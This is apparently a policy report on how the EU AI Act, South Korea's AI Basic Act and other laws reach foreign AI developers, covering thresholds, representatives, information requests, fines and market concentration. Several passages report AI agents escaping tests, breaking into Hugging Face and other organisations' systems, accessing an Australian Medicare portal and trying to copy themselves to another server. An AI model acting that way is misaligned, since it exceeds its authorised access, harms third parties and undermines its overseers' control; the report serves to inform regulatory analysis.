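Only the first route covers general-purpose models. The other two apply to AI systems, which are finished products or tools built on a model. Suppose an Indian firm uses an American model to sort job applications for a German employer. The output rule covers the Indian firm and whoever provided the sorting system. It does not cover the American developer merely because the system uses its model, though the developer may come under the Act by directly supplying the model in the EU.

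The output rule has a known ambiguity. Under Article 2, the Act applies if the output "is used" in the EU, but the Act's introductory recitals refer to output "intended to be used" there. If an American consultant sends a client an AI-written analysis and the client forwards it to Madrid, the consultant falls under the Act on the first wording but probably not on the second. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital can't override an article.

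Companies have some reason to stay outside the scope of EU rules. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add as much as 17% to development costs. They expect some firms to distance their products from the EU market while obeying the letter of the law. For a frontier developer with billions in revenue, €400,000 is too little to justify leaving Europe, but a delayed release or a forced change to the model would cost far more.

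The Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act, but only the EU's courts can settle what it means.

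### The systemic-risk threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act reduces these duties for some open-weight models. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

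Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One sign of impact is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

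A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Because developers book their chips in advance, they can learn this early enough that the deadline falls before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how a capable model can stay below the line. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters used for each token, times the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

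6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold.

A developer could also stay below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to do this, drawn from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and computing for longer at inference. In its example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. The EU threshold does not count computation at inference. The Commission's power to designate models fills part of this gap, but the Commission must first find the model and gather evidence about it, whereas a developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission itself.

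### The authorised representative

A regulator in Brussels can't easily deliver a letter to a company with no address in the EU. Article 54 of the EU AI Act therefore requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative can be a subsidiary or an outside firm.

The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documents and met its other duties, and must keep a copy of the documents for ten years. It must also hand over information when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, asks for it and gives a reason. The office can contact the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the office why.

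Yew and colleagues connect the rule to the Act's aim of treating EU and foreign providers alike. The representative's duty to resign may also give the office a warning from someone who has seen the documents. But the representative may not hold any of the developer's money, so the office may still have nothing to seize.

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not change the compute threshold, the representative rule or the three routes into the Act.

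### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, is based more explicitly on effects, applying to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. A developer could therefore come under it without having an office in Korea. The law exempts AI used solely for defence or national security.

A foreign AI company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds set by government decree: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the company's safety reports and deals with the science ministry. If the representative breaks the Act while doing this, the law treats the company as having broken it.

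Unlike Korea, the EU has no size test, so even a start-up with a single European customer needs a representative unless its model qualifies for the open-source exception. Korea's test spares small companies this requirement, but a small developer with a dangerous model could have no one in the country for officials to question.

Korea's strictest safety duties also cover fewer models than the EU's. Schwab and colleagues explain that the Korean duties apply only if a model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, is state of the art, and meets a test for the severity of its risks. In the EU, training compute alone creates a presumption that the strictest duties apply. A company could therefore have to submit a risk assessment for a model to the European Commission but not to the Korean ministry.

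### Three imagined developers

Suppose an American company with no European office sells access to its model to customers in France through an API. The EU AI Act clearly covers it, since the recitals name APIs as a way of placing a model on the market. The company needs an EU representative before its first sale, and it must notify the Commission if training passed 10^25 operations. Whether it also needed a representative in Korea would depend on its sales or user numbers there.

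It is less clear how far EU copyright rules apply to what this company does in its home country. Its copyright policy has to comply with EU law, and a recital extends this to training that took place elsewhere. Some lawyers accept that as a condition of selling in Europe. Others argue that copyright law is territorial, and that a recital can't make copying in Nevada subject to European rules. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so Kyrychenko and colleagues are wrong to write that foreign companies must follow it if they want access to the market. A developer that refuses to sign the code has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

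The developer might also sell only to an American software firm, which then sells a product in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer is still the provider of the model unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the software firm takes over the provider's duties. No court has yet decided what happens if a developer puts such a ban in its contracts but knows that its customers ignore the ban.

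The Commission would probably treat a Chinese company as a provider in the EU even if it published its model's weights on an American website and sold nothing. The EU AI Act's recitals list direct download as a way of placing a model on the market, and the Commission's guidelines include public repositories.

The company's lawyers could argue that a free upload isn't a commercial activity if the company earns nothing from it, although a business that publishes weights to attract customers or investors would struggle to argue this. They could also argue that uploading a file to a page open to the whole world doesn't supply the EU market in particular. The test in EU product law is normally whether an online seller targets European buyers, for example by offering delivery there, and that is hard to apply to a file anyone can download.

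The EU doesn't require a company to appoint a representative if it releases the model's weights under a free and open licence and the model poses no systemic risk. A model trained like DeepSeek-V3 could qualify for this exemption, unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the company would normally need a representative even if it published the weights. Korea's Act could also apply if Koreans used the model, but people who run downloaded copies don't appear in the developer's user numbers, so the company might not have to appoint a representative there however popular its model became.

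The third developer is an American company that keeps its best model for its own researchers. If all its work takes place in the United States, the EU's rules for general-purpose models almost certainly don't apply, because the company has placed nothing on the EU market. The EU's definition of these models also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Korea's Act covers companies that provide AI or AI products to others, so it doesn't apply to purely internal use either.

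A secret model can still come under the Act if it helps to serve customers. A recital exempts a model that its developer uses for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission takes this to mean that other internal uses can count as placing the model on the market. A secret model used to run a service for Europeans would probably be covered. If the model only wrote training data or code for a weaker model on sale in Europe, lawyers could argue either way about whether that work was essential to the weaker model.

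Using an AI system inside the EU can also count as putting it into service, even if a company built it for its own use. Ansari cites Matteo Pistillo, who concludes that the Act covers internally deployed AI systems, with only narrow exceptions. That reading is strongest when a company's staff use the system in the EU, for example in Paris. But most duties on AI systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, and writing code for the next model isn't on the list.

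The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Yew and colleagues warn that companies could stretch this exemption, much as Japan used a scientific exception to kill about 330 whales a year. A developer could claim that a model that helps design its successors exists only for research. That claim would be much weaker once the company also used the model to write its products.

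California's duty to report on internal use covers activity that the EU's market-based rules largely miss. This gap matters because a developer can keep its most capable model in-house for months, and a model can cause harm without being released, for instance if an agent breaks out of a test. The 2026 amendments to the EU's rules kept the focus on supply and use. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, but a recital says the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability.

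### What other jurisdictions have enacted

The EU and South Korea are unusual in writing binding rules for developers. The best evidence for this is a study that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan. By the study's definition, none of the twenty hosts a frontier developer.

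Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. The team used AI models to help extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. When a complete search found nothing on one of these subjects, the team recorded this as a result.

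They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22%) were in binding law already in force. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half. Britain had 12 and South Korea eight. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

These counts are a better measure of how much governments have written than of how strict they are. The researchers usually counted each section of a document once, so a long guide can outscore a short, demanding law. They also built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They left out defence and national security, and they didn't study whether anyone obeys the rules. In Japan, companies reportedly treat a ministry's guidance as an order even though it isn't law.

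Testing is the clearest example of an area with many rules but few binding ones. Of 136 provisions, six were binding, and only four of those required anyone to carry out an evaluation. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But elsewhere in the paper they count Article 30 of South Korea's Act as a binding provision that reaches the developer. Their conclusion still seems right, because under Article 30 companies need only make an effort to get high-impact AI certified before they provide it. South Korea's binding duties on developers concern assessing and managing risk.

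Outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put demanding duties on providers, but none had passed when the study ended. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own for general-purpose AI, and a reviewer told the researchers that the country relies on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

### Why most duties fall on users and sellers

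A government can put duties on a bank that uses AI much more easily than on the foreign company that trained the model, because it already licenses the bank, has its address and receives its reports. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. About four in five existed before they took on AI, and these mostly regulate the same companies as before.

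Guidance from a regulator that licenses companies can have force without a new law. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that isn't formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A developer in California holds no comparable permission that the central bank could withdraw.

Existing law also deals mostly with what people do. Fraud and the sharing of abusive images were already crimes, so a parliament only had to extend the law to versions made with AI. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 concern a use of AI and 24 concern a capability. To ban a capability, a government has to define it, decide how to test for it and get access to the model. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

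Governments can still influence a foreign developer as customers. In its purchasing rules for generative AI, Japan's government asks suppliers to show test results and asks for another check after a major update. A foreign developer that wants the contract has to respond, so Japan doesn't need legal authority over work done in California. But the rules apply only to companies that sell to the government, and a small country's order may be worth too little for a developer to change its model.

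Schwab and colleagues suggest that rules on use may be a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to regulate developers. Such rules suit harms that a bank or hospital can prevent, for example by having a person check a loan decision, much better than they suit a fault in the model itself. A bank may have to report a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment. If its AI agent tried and failed to copy itself to another server, the attempt might involve none of these, so the bank might not have to report it.

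## What happens when a regulator acts against a developer abroad

A regulator normally starts by talking to a developer and takes stronger measures only if that fails. The European Union has an unusually full set of measures for frontier AI, from an informal meeting to an order to take a model off the market. The Commission's AI Office has had the formal powers since 2 August 2026. Its first hard case came before then, in July, when two American developers' tests went badly wrong.

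### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

OpenAI was testing two of its models when about 700 agents running on them worked together to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it took until 20 July to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

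Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a configuration error at Irregular, a testing partner, had given the models real internet access.

Hugging Face could ask OpenAI for an explanation but would have had to sue to compel one. American authorities could demand answers at once, and several states and the FTC are investigating. When OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the AI Act's duties had applied to the company for a year, but the European Commission could not enforce them until about two weeks later.

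Australia opened an inquiry after an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials can read the portal's logs, which record what the agent did, but they need OpenAI's records of the agent's instructions and reasoning to find out why it did so. Australia has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it relies mainly on general laws. Its Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in the country, and the privacy commissioner can demand documents from them. But those powers concern personal data and don't give Australian officials a right to test the model.

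### Informal contact

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). This kind of contact requires only that the developer be willing to talk. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes compliance talks as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

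A developer breaks no rule by declining to talk. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, though Britain has no law requiring developers to allow such tests.

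Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Office would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access before then. The approaching deadline may have contributed to the offer, although the company was also under pressure from the press.

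Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from news reports. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a problem for every kind of inquiry, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

### Requests for information

The Commission first used its formal powers in late August, when it sent two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, one set covered model security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Its recipients included developers of the most advanced models, and Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with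 EU copyright law.

These requests almost certainly date from 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received the requests.

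There is also some confusion about whether the companies had to answer the August requests, but the requests were binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and in EU competition law a company may decline to answer a simple request. Mondaq explains that the same is true when the AI Office questions a company about certain AI systems. For general-purpose models, however, under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the provider or its representative "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and there is no optional kind of request.

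A company that ignores such a request, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine. It remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it. The Commission must state in the request why it wants the information and when the answer is due.

These rules don't guarantee a full answer, even from a company with a European office. In an unrelated case about foreign subsidies, the Commission's preliminary view is that the Chinese shopping site Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Officials had already made a surprise inspection of Temu in Ireland. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't allow searches of a model developer's premises. The AI Office can inspect premises when it investigates a product, such as ChatGPT, that a developer has built on its own model, but the engineers and test records it most wants to see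 may be in San Francisco.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and how each company had since changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

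Almost four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was asking for basic facts. Virkkunen said that developers had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the reports didn't give her office an overall picture. Throughout those months, a developer in California had records containing much of the information her office lacked.

### Testing the model

Written answers can be wrong even when the developer is honest, so the Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer has to provide the access needed for these tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far that access can go. The Commission may ask to use the model through an API, see its source code and weights, or examine the computers that run it. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can see.

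The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the developer could study the questions and train the model to answer them well, which would make later tests useless. For a similar reason, the Commission must check whether an expert has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months before it appoints them.

If a developer refuses access to a closed model, the Commission can fine it but can't obtain the weights, which are usually on servers in the United States. An official with a warrant in California would have a better chance of obtaining them. With an open-weight model, the Commission can download the weights and test them without the developer's help, though it would still lack the developer's internal records.

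Testing at this level takes skilled people. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has estimated it needs 53 more posts, but a Council of the EU document ties these to the office's new job of supervising AI products, so they may do little for model testing.

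Forty people can probably test a few models well, particularly with outside experts, but they could not test every new version from every developer. The office would have to choose which models to test, and a developer that expected not to be tested would have less reason to prepare. By early December the Commission had not announced any compulsory evaluation.

### Orders to correct a problem

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to write missing documents, publish a training summary or appoint a representative without testing anything first. But it can order a developer to reduce a model's systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that delays access to its model therefore also delays any such order.

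For a closed model, only the developer can carry out the order. The Commission can instead accept a promise from the developer and make it binding. The Act calls these orders requests, but a developer that fails to comply can be fined.

### Fines

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine for a developer at 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can impose a fine if the developer, deliberately or through negligence, broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to a model or ignored an order. The fines of up to 7% that press reports sometimes mention apply to banned uses of AI.

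Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. If the company earns only as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the maximum in 2027 will be nearly $1 billion. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up. The fine must be proportionate, however, and the EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

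Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine and another five years to collect it. The article mentions periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies, but sets no amount for them. It is unclear whether the Commission could use them against a developer that kept refusing to comply.

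The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings would let the Commission pursue a fine, but it could still close the case without one.

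The companies would have a serious defence. The Act mostly exempts models that a developer is still researching or testing, and these incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply to testing, but argued that they do apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects that this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

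The Commission has a narrower argument that may be safer. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. A developer with such a model on the market could have broken that duty by running a dangerous test carelessly, even if the test took place in California. The argument is harder to apply if the developer had never released the model it was testing.

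The companies could also argue that a fine would be retroactive. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission had any power to fine OpenAI, and EU law generally forbids imposing a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk controls continued after 2 August, or that a company had answered its questions inaccurately.

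### Removal from the market

The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage. Such an order could take effect much sooner than a fine.

OpenAI could obey such an order by cutting off customers in the EU. Unlike the American order on Claude Fable 5, a European order would probably leave the model running everywhere else. An agent that escaped from a test in Texas could still attack a company in Lyon.

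If a developer refused to comply, the Commission could fine it and try to act through companies inside the EU, such as app stores, cloud providers and businesses that had built the model into their products. Acting through them would also take a tool away from European firms that had done nothing wrong, so the threat is more credible when customers can switch to another model.

### DeepSeek in Italy

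OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers in the EU. DeepSeek had no office there when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to it on 28 January 2025. The Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected, on what legal basis, and whether the company stored the data in China. It gave DeepSeek 20 days to answer.

DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This argument was weak because EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even for free. Two days after first writing to DeepSeek, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

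The Garante therefore got very little information, but the app became harder for new users in Italy to get. Apple and Google matter in such cases because they have a lot to lose in Europe, even if DeepSeek doesn't. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to both companies as illegal content after DeepSeek did not act on her request to withdraw it. They had to consider her report but could decide for themselves what to do.

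OpenAI also had no European office when the Garante took similar action against ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy, made changes and restored it within a month. The lack of an office therefore can't explain the difference. OpenAI wanted paying customers in Europe and had already appointed a representative there.

DeepSeek cooperated more with another Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator. In June 2025, that regulator opened a case over whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning that its chatbot could give false information. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. Better warnings are easy to provide, whereas the Garante had asked how the company handled all of its users' data. A regulator with little power over a foreign developer may do best with demands that are easy to meet.

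### The fines on Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI is not a frontier developer, but its case shows what can happen when a regulator imposes a large fine on a company abroad. Clearview collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Several European authorities found that it had broken data protection law.

| Country | Year | Fine |
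|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines in EU countries add up to €95.7 million. As far as is publicly known, it had paid none of this by late 2025. After the Dutch decision, the company said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the fine unenforceable. A tribunal cancelled the British fine in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement, but a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025.

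To put more pressure on Clearview, the Dutch regulator considered whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which would matter if they travelled to Europe. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 with the same aim.

Lawsuits against Clearview got further in American courts, which the company couldn't dismiss as foreign. In 2022, it settled a case in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million.

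A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be much easier to collect than one on Clearview. Courts in EU countries can enforce a Commission fine against property there, and both developers have Irish subsidiaries and European customers who owe them money. A fine on a small developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe would be harder to collect. Even the maximum fine could do little more than deter it from opening a European office.

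### Pressure from the United States

A fine that the Commission can collect may still have political consequences. In September 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. Xinhua's *EU probes Meta over AI access to WhatsApp* (2025) notes that the United States has repeatedly described such actions as aimed at American firms. President Trump threatened a trade investigation, which could have led to new tariffs.

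In December 2025, the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in the United States if the EU didn't change its policies. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. The Commission depends on national governments for support, and those that export heavily to the United States have reason to ask it to be careful.

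The pressure has not stopped the EU from fining technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU fined them billions of euros in a single week that July. The threats may still have had an effect, because nobody outside the Commission knows which cases it dropped or delayed. AI may also be more sensitive than online advertising, since Trump has made American dominance in AI a central aim.

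Supporters of tough enforcement reply that penalties have to be used to be credible. A developer that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion fine has reason to spend up to $100 million to avoid it. If it thinks the Commission will never impose one, it has no such reason, however high the maximum. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to back the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asks for more capacity to check what developers report, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

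A heavy fine could make other developers more guarded. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early in July and August, when they had little reason to expect a penalty for what they disclosed. After a fine, their lawyers might advise them to report only what the law requires. The Commission could limit this by treating late or misleading reports much more harshly than incidents reported promptly. Article 101 allows it to fine a developer for misleading answers alone.

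Political changes in the US may also make it easier for the Commission to act. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reports that the EU hopes the Democrats' gains in Congress will make agreement on AI rules easier. But Trump still controls most trade measures, so a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring retaliation before Congress responded. A country such as Australia would face the same pressure but have less bargaining power, because its market is much smaller.

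## How the number of developers and published models affects oversight

About forty people work in the European Commission's AI safety unit. They can question OpenAI and Anthropic in detail partly because few other companies train models as capable. With a hundred such developers, the unit would have fewer than one person for every two companies. A concentrated field therefore looks easier to regulate, but that depends heavily on how the large developers use their position and how long their models' abilities remain exclusive to them.

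### The case for a concentrated field

Large developers have more to lose than small ones. If a small company causes damage worth more than everything it owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining loss, so the threat of a bigger fine makes no difference to it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A large developer such as Anthropic could pay a $1 billion fine and would want to avoid one. It can also afford the staff that careful testing requires.

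Large developers' computers are also easier to find. Ansari observes that current compute rules suit a time when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations. Large developers also have few cloud suppliers. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues for cloud companies to keep records for regulators, verify what developers report and help enforce the rules.

However, the number of firms a regulator has to watch depends on the rule it is enforcing. The Commission's August requests about training data went to more than 30 companies, and only to those that had published no summary and had not taken part in informal talks. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

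Far fewer companies train the largest models. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in a list that ends in mid-2025. Twelve developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

Companies with enough money to pay a large fine can also afford a long appeal. Intel's dispute over the European Commission's 2009 fine lasted until 2024.

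A regulator can learn the most from data centres while a model is being trained, because the customer is then one identifiable company running a job that lasts for weeks. Once the model is finished, people use it through a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. Ansari notes that monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring training would.

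### What large developers can do in return

When there are few leading developers, a regulator that needs their cooperation has to bargain with them, and a single refusal leaves a large gap in any voluntary scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused in July 2025, though it still has to obey the AI Act.

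Large developers also try to influence the law. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations of the RAISE Act, but the version the governor accepted caps them at $3 million. Nobody can say how much lobbying contributed to these outcomes, since both governors had their own reasons to worry about driving away a growing industry.

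The leading developers sometimes disagree about regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side. This rivalry probably leaves the industry with less influence than a monopolist would have, because a monopolist would have no competitors to contradict it.

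Companies can also influence regulators when their industry isn't concentrated. In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Enforcement against model developers began on schedule. Lobbying wasn't the only cause of the delay, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Still, ordinary firms that make or use AI products gained the most from it.

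Developers' greatest advantage over regulators may be what they know. The Commission has tried to catch up by recruiting a panel of 60 independent experts and an Oxford computer scientist as lead adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It has also opened channels for reports from whistleblowers and from companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means placing evaluators inside a developer's company.

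Regulators can also judge a developer's claims more easily when there are several developers. They can compare the developers' answers, and rivals have a reason to report each other's faults, as Amazon reportedly did before the American order on Claude Fable 5.

A developer's models are harder to remove when people depend on them. During the 18-day suspension of Fable 5, customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. If a country's hospitals and banks all relied on one model with no close substitute, its government would hesitate to switch that model off even for an afternoon. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found that unofficial resellers offer access to closed models in places where developers don't sell them, so removal would also be incomplete.

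### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Regulation can itself make a field more concentrated. Much of the cost of documents, audits and a safety team is the same however many customers a developer has, so developers with fewer sales must recover more of it from each sale. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $500 million on a model. It would add about 9% at $56 million, the rough guess given earlier for DeepSeek's research computing on V3, and would double the costs of a developer that spends $5 million.

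The cost of complying with the AI Act is still uncertain, because the estimates that Yew and colleagues cite predate enforcement. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a longer record. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that new app releases fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that concentration among the companies that supply websites with advertising and analytics tools rose by about 17% in the law's first week, as websites dropped smaller suppliers.

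These costs are real, but an app can be built in a weekend, and many of the apps that vanished had few users. A company that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run won't give up because of paperwork. The GDPR evidence is more relevant to small developers and companies that adapt open-weight models. These businesses keep prices low but rarely threaten the frontier leaders.

Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them from the strictest duties. California, New York and Illinois apply theirs only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts most newcomers from requirements for audits and safety frameworks, and it leaves officials with only a few companies to check for compliance.

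A revenue threshold can miss developers of dangerous models, because revenue measures what a company can afford, not the danger its models pose. In 2024 Anthropic had revenue of $386 million. The following May it released Claude Opus 4, which took about 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Epoch calls speculative. If California's SB 53 had been in force then, Anthropic would have counted as a frontier developer but avoided the duties for large ones, because the law uses the previous year's revenue. Safe Superintelligence could spend billions without selling anything, and a developer that gives away its weights may earn little even if many people use them.

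A legislature could close most of this gap by accepting high spending as an alternative to high revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but its stricter tiers also require at least $50 million in revenue, so they would not cover a company with no revenue.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

Revenue thresholds can miss a dangerous newcomer, while fixed compute thresholds cover more models every year. In the spring of 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how quickly the number of covered models would grow.

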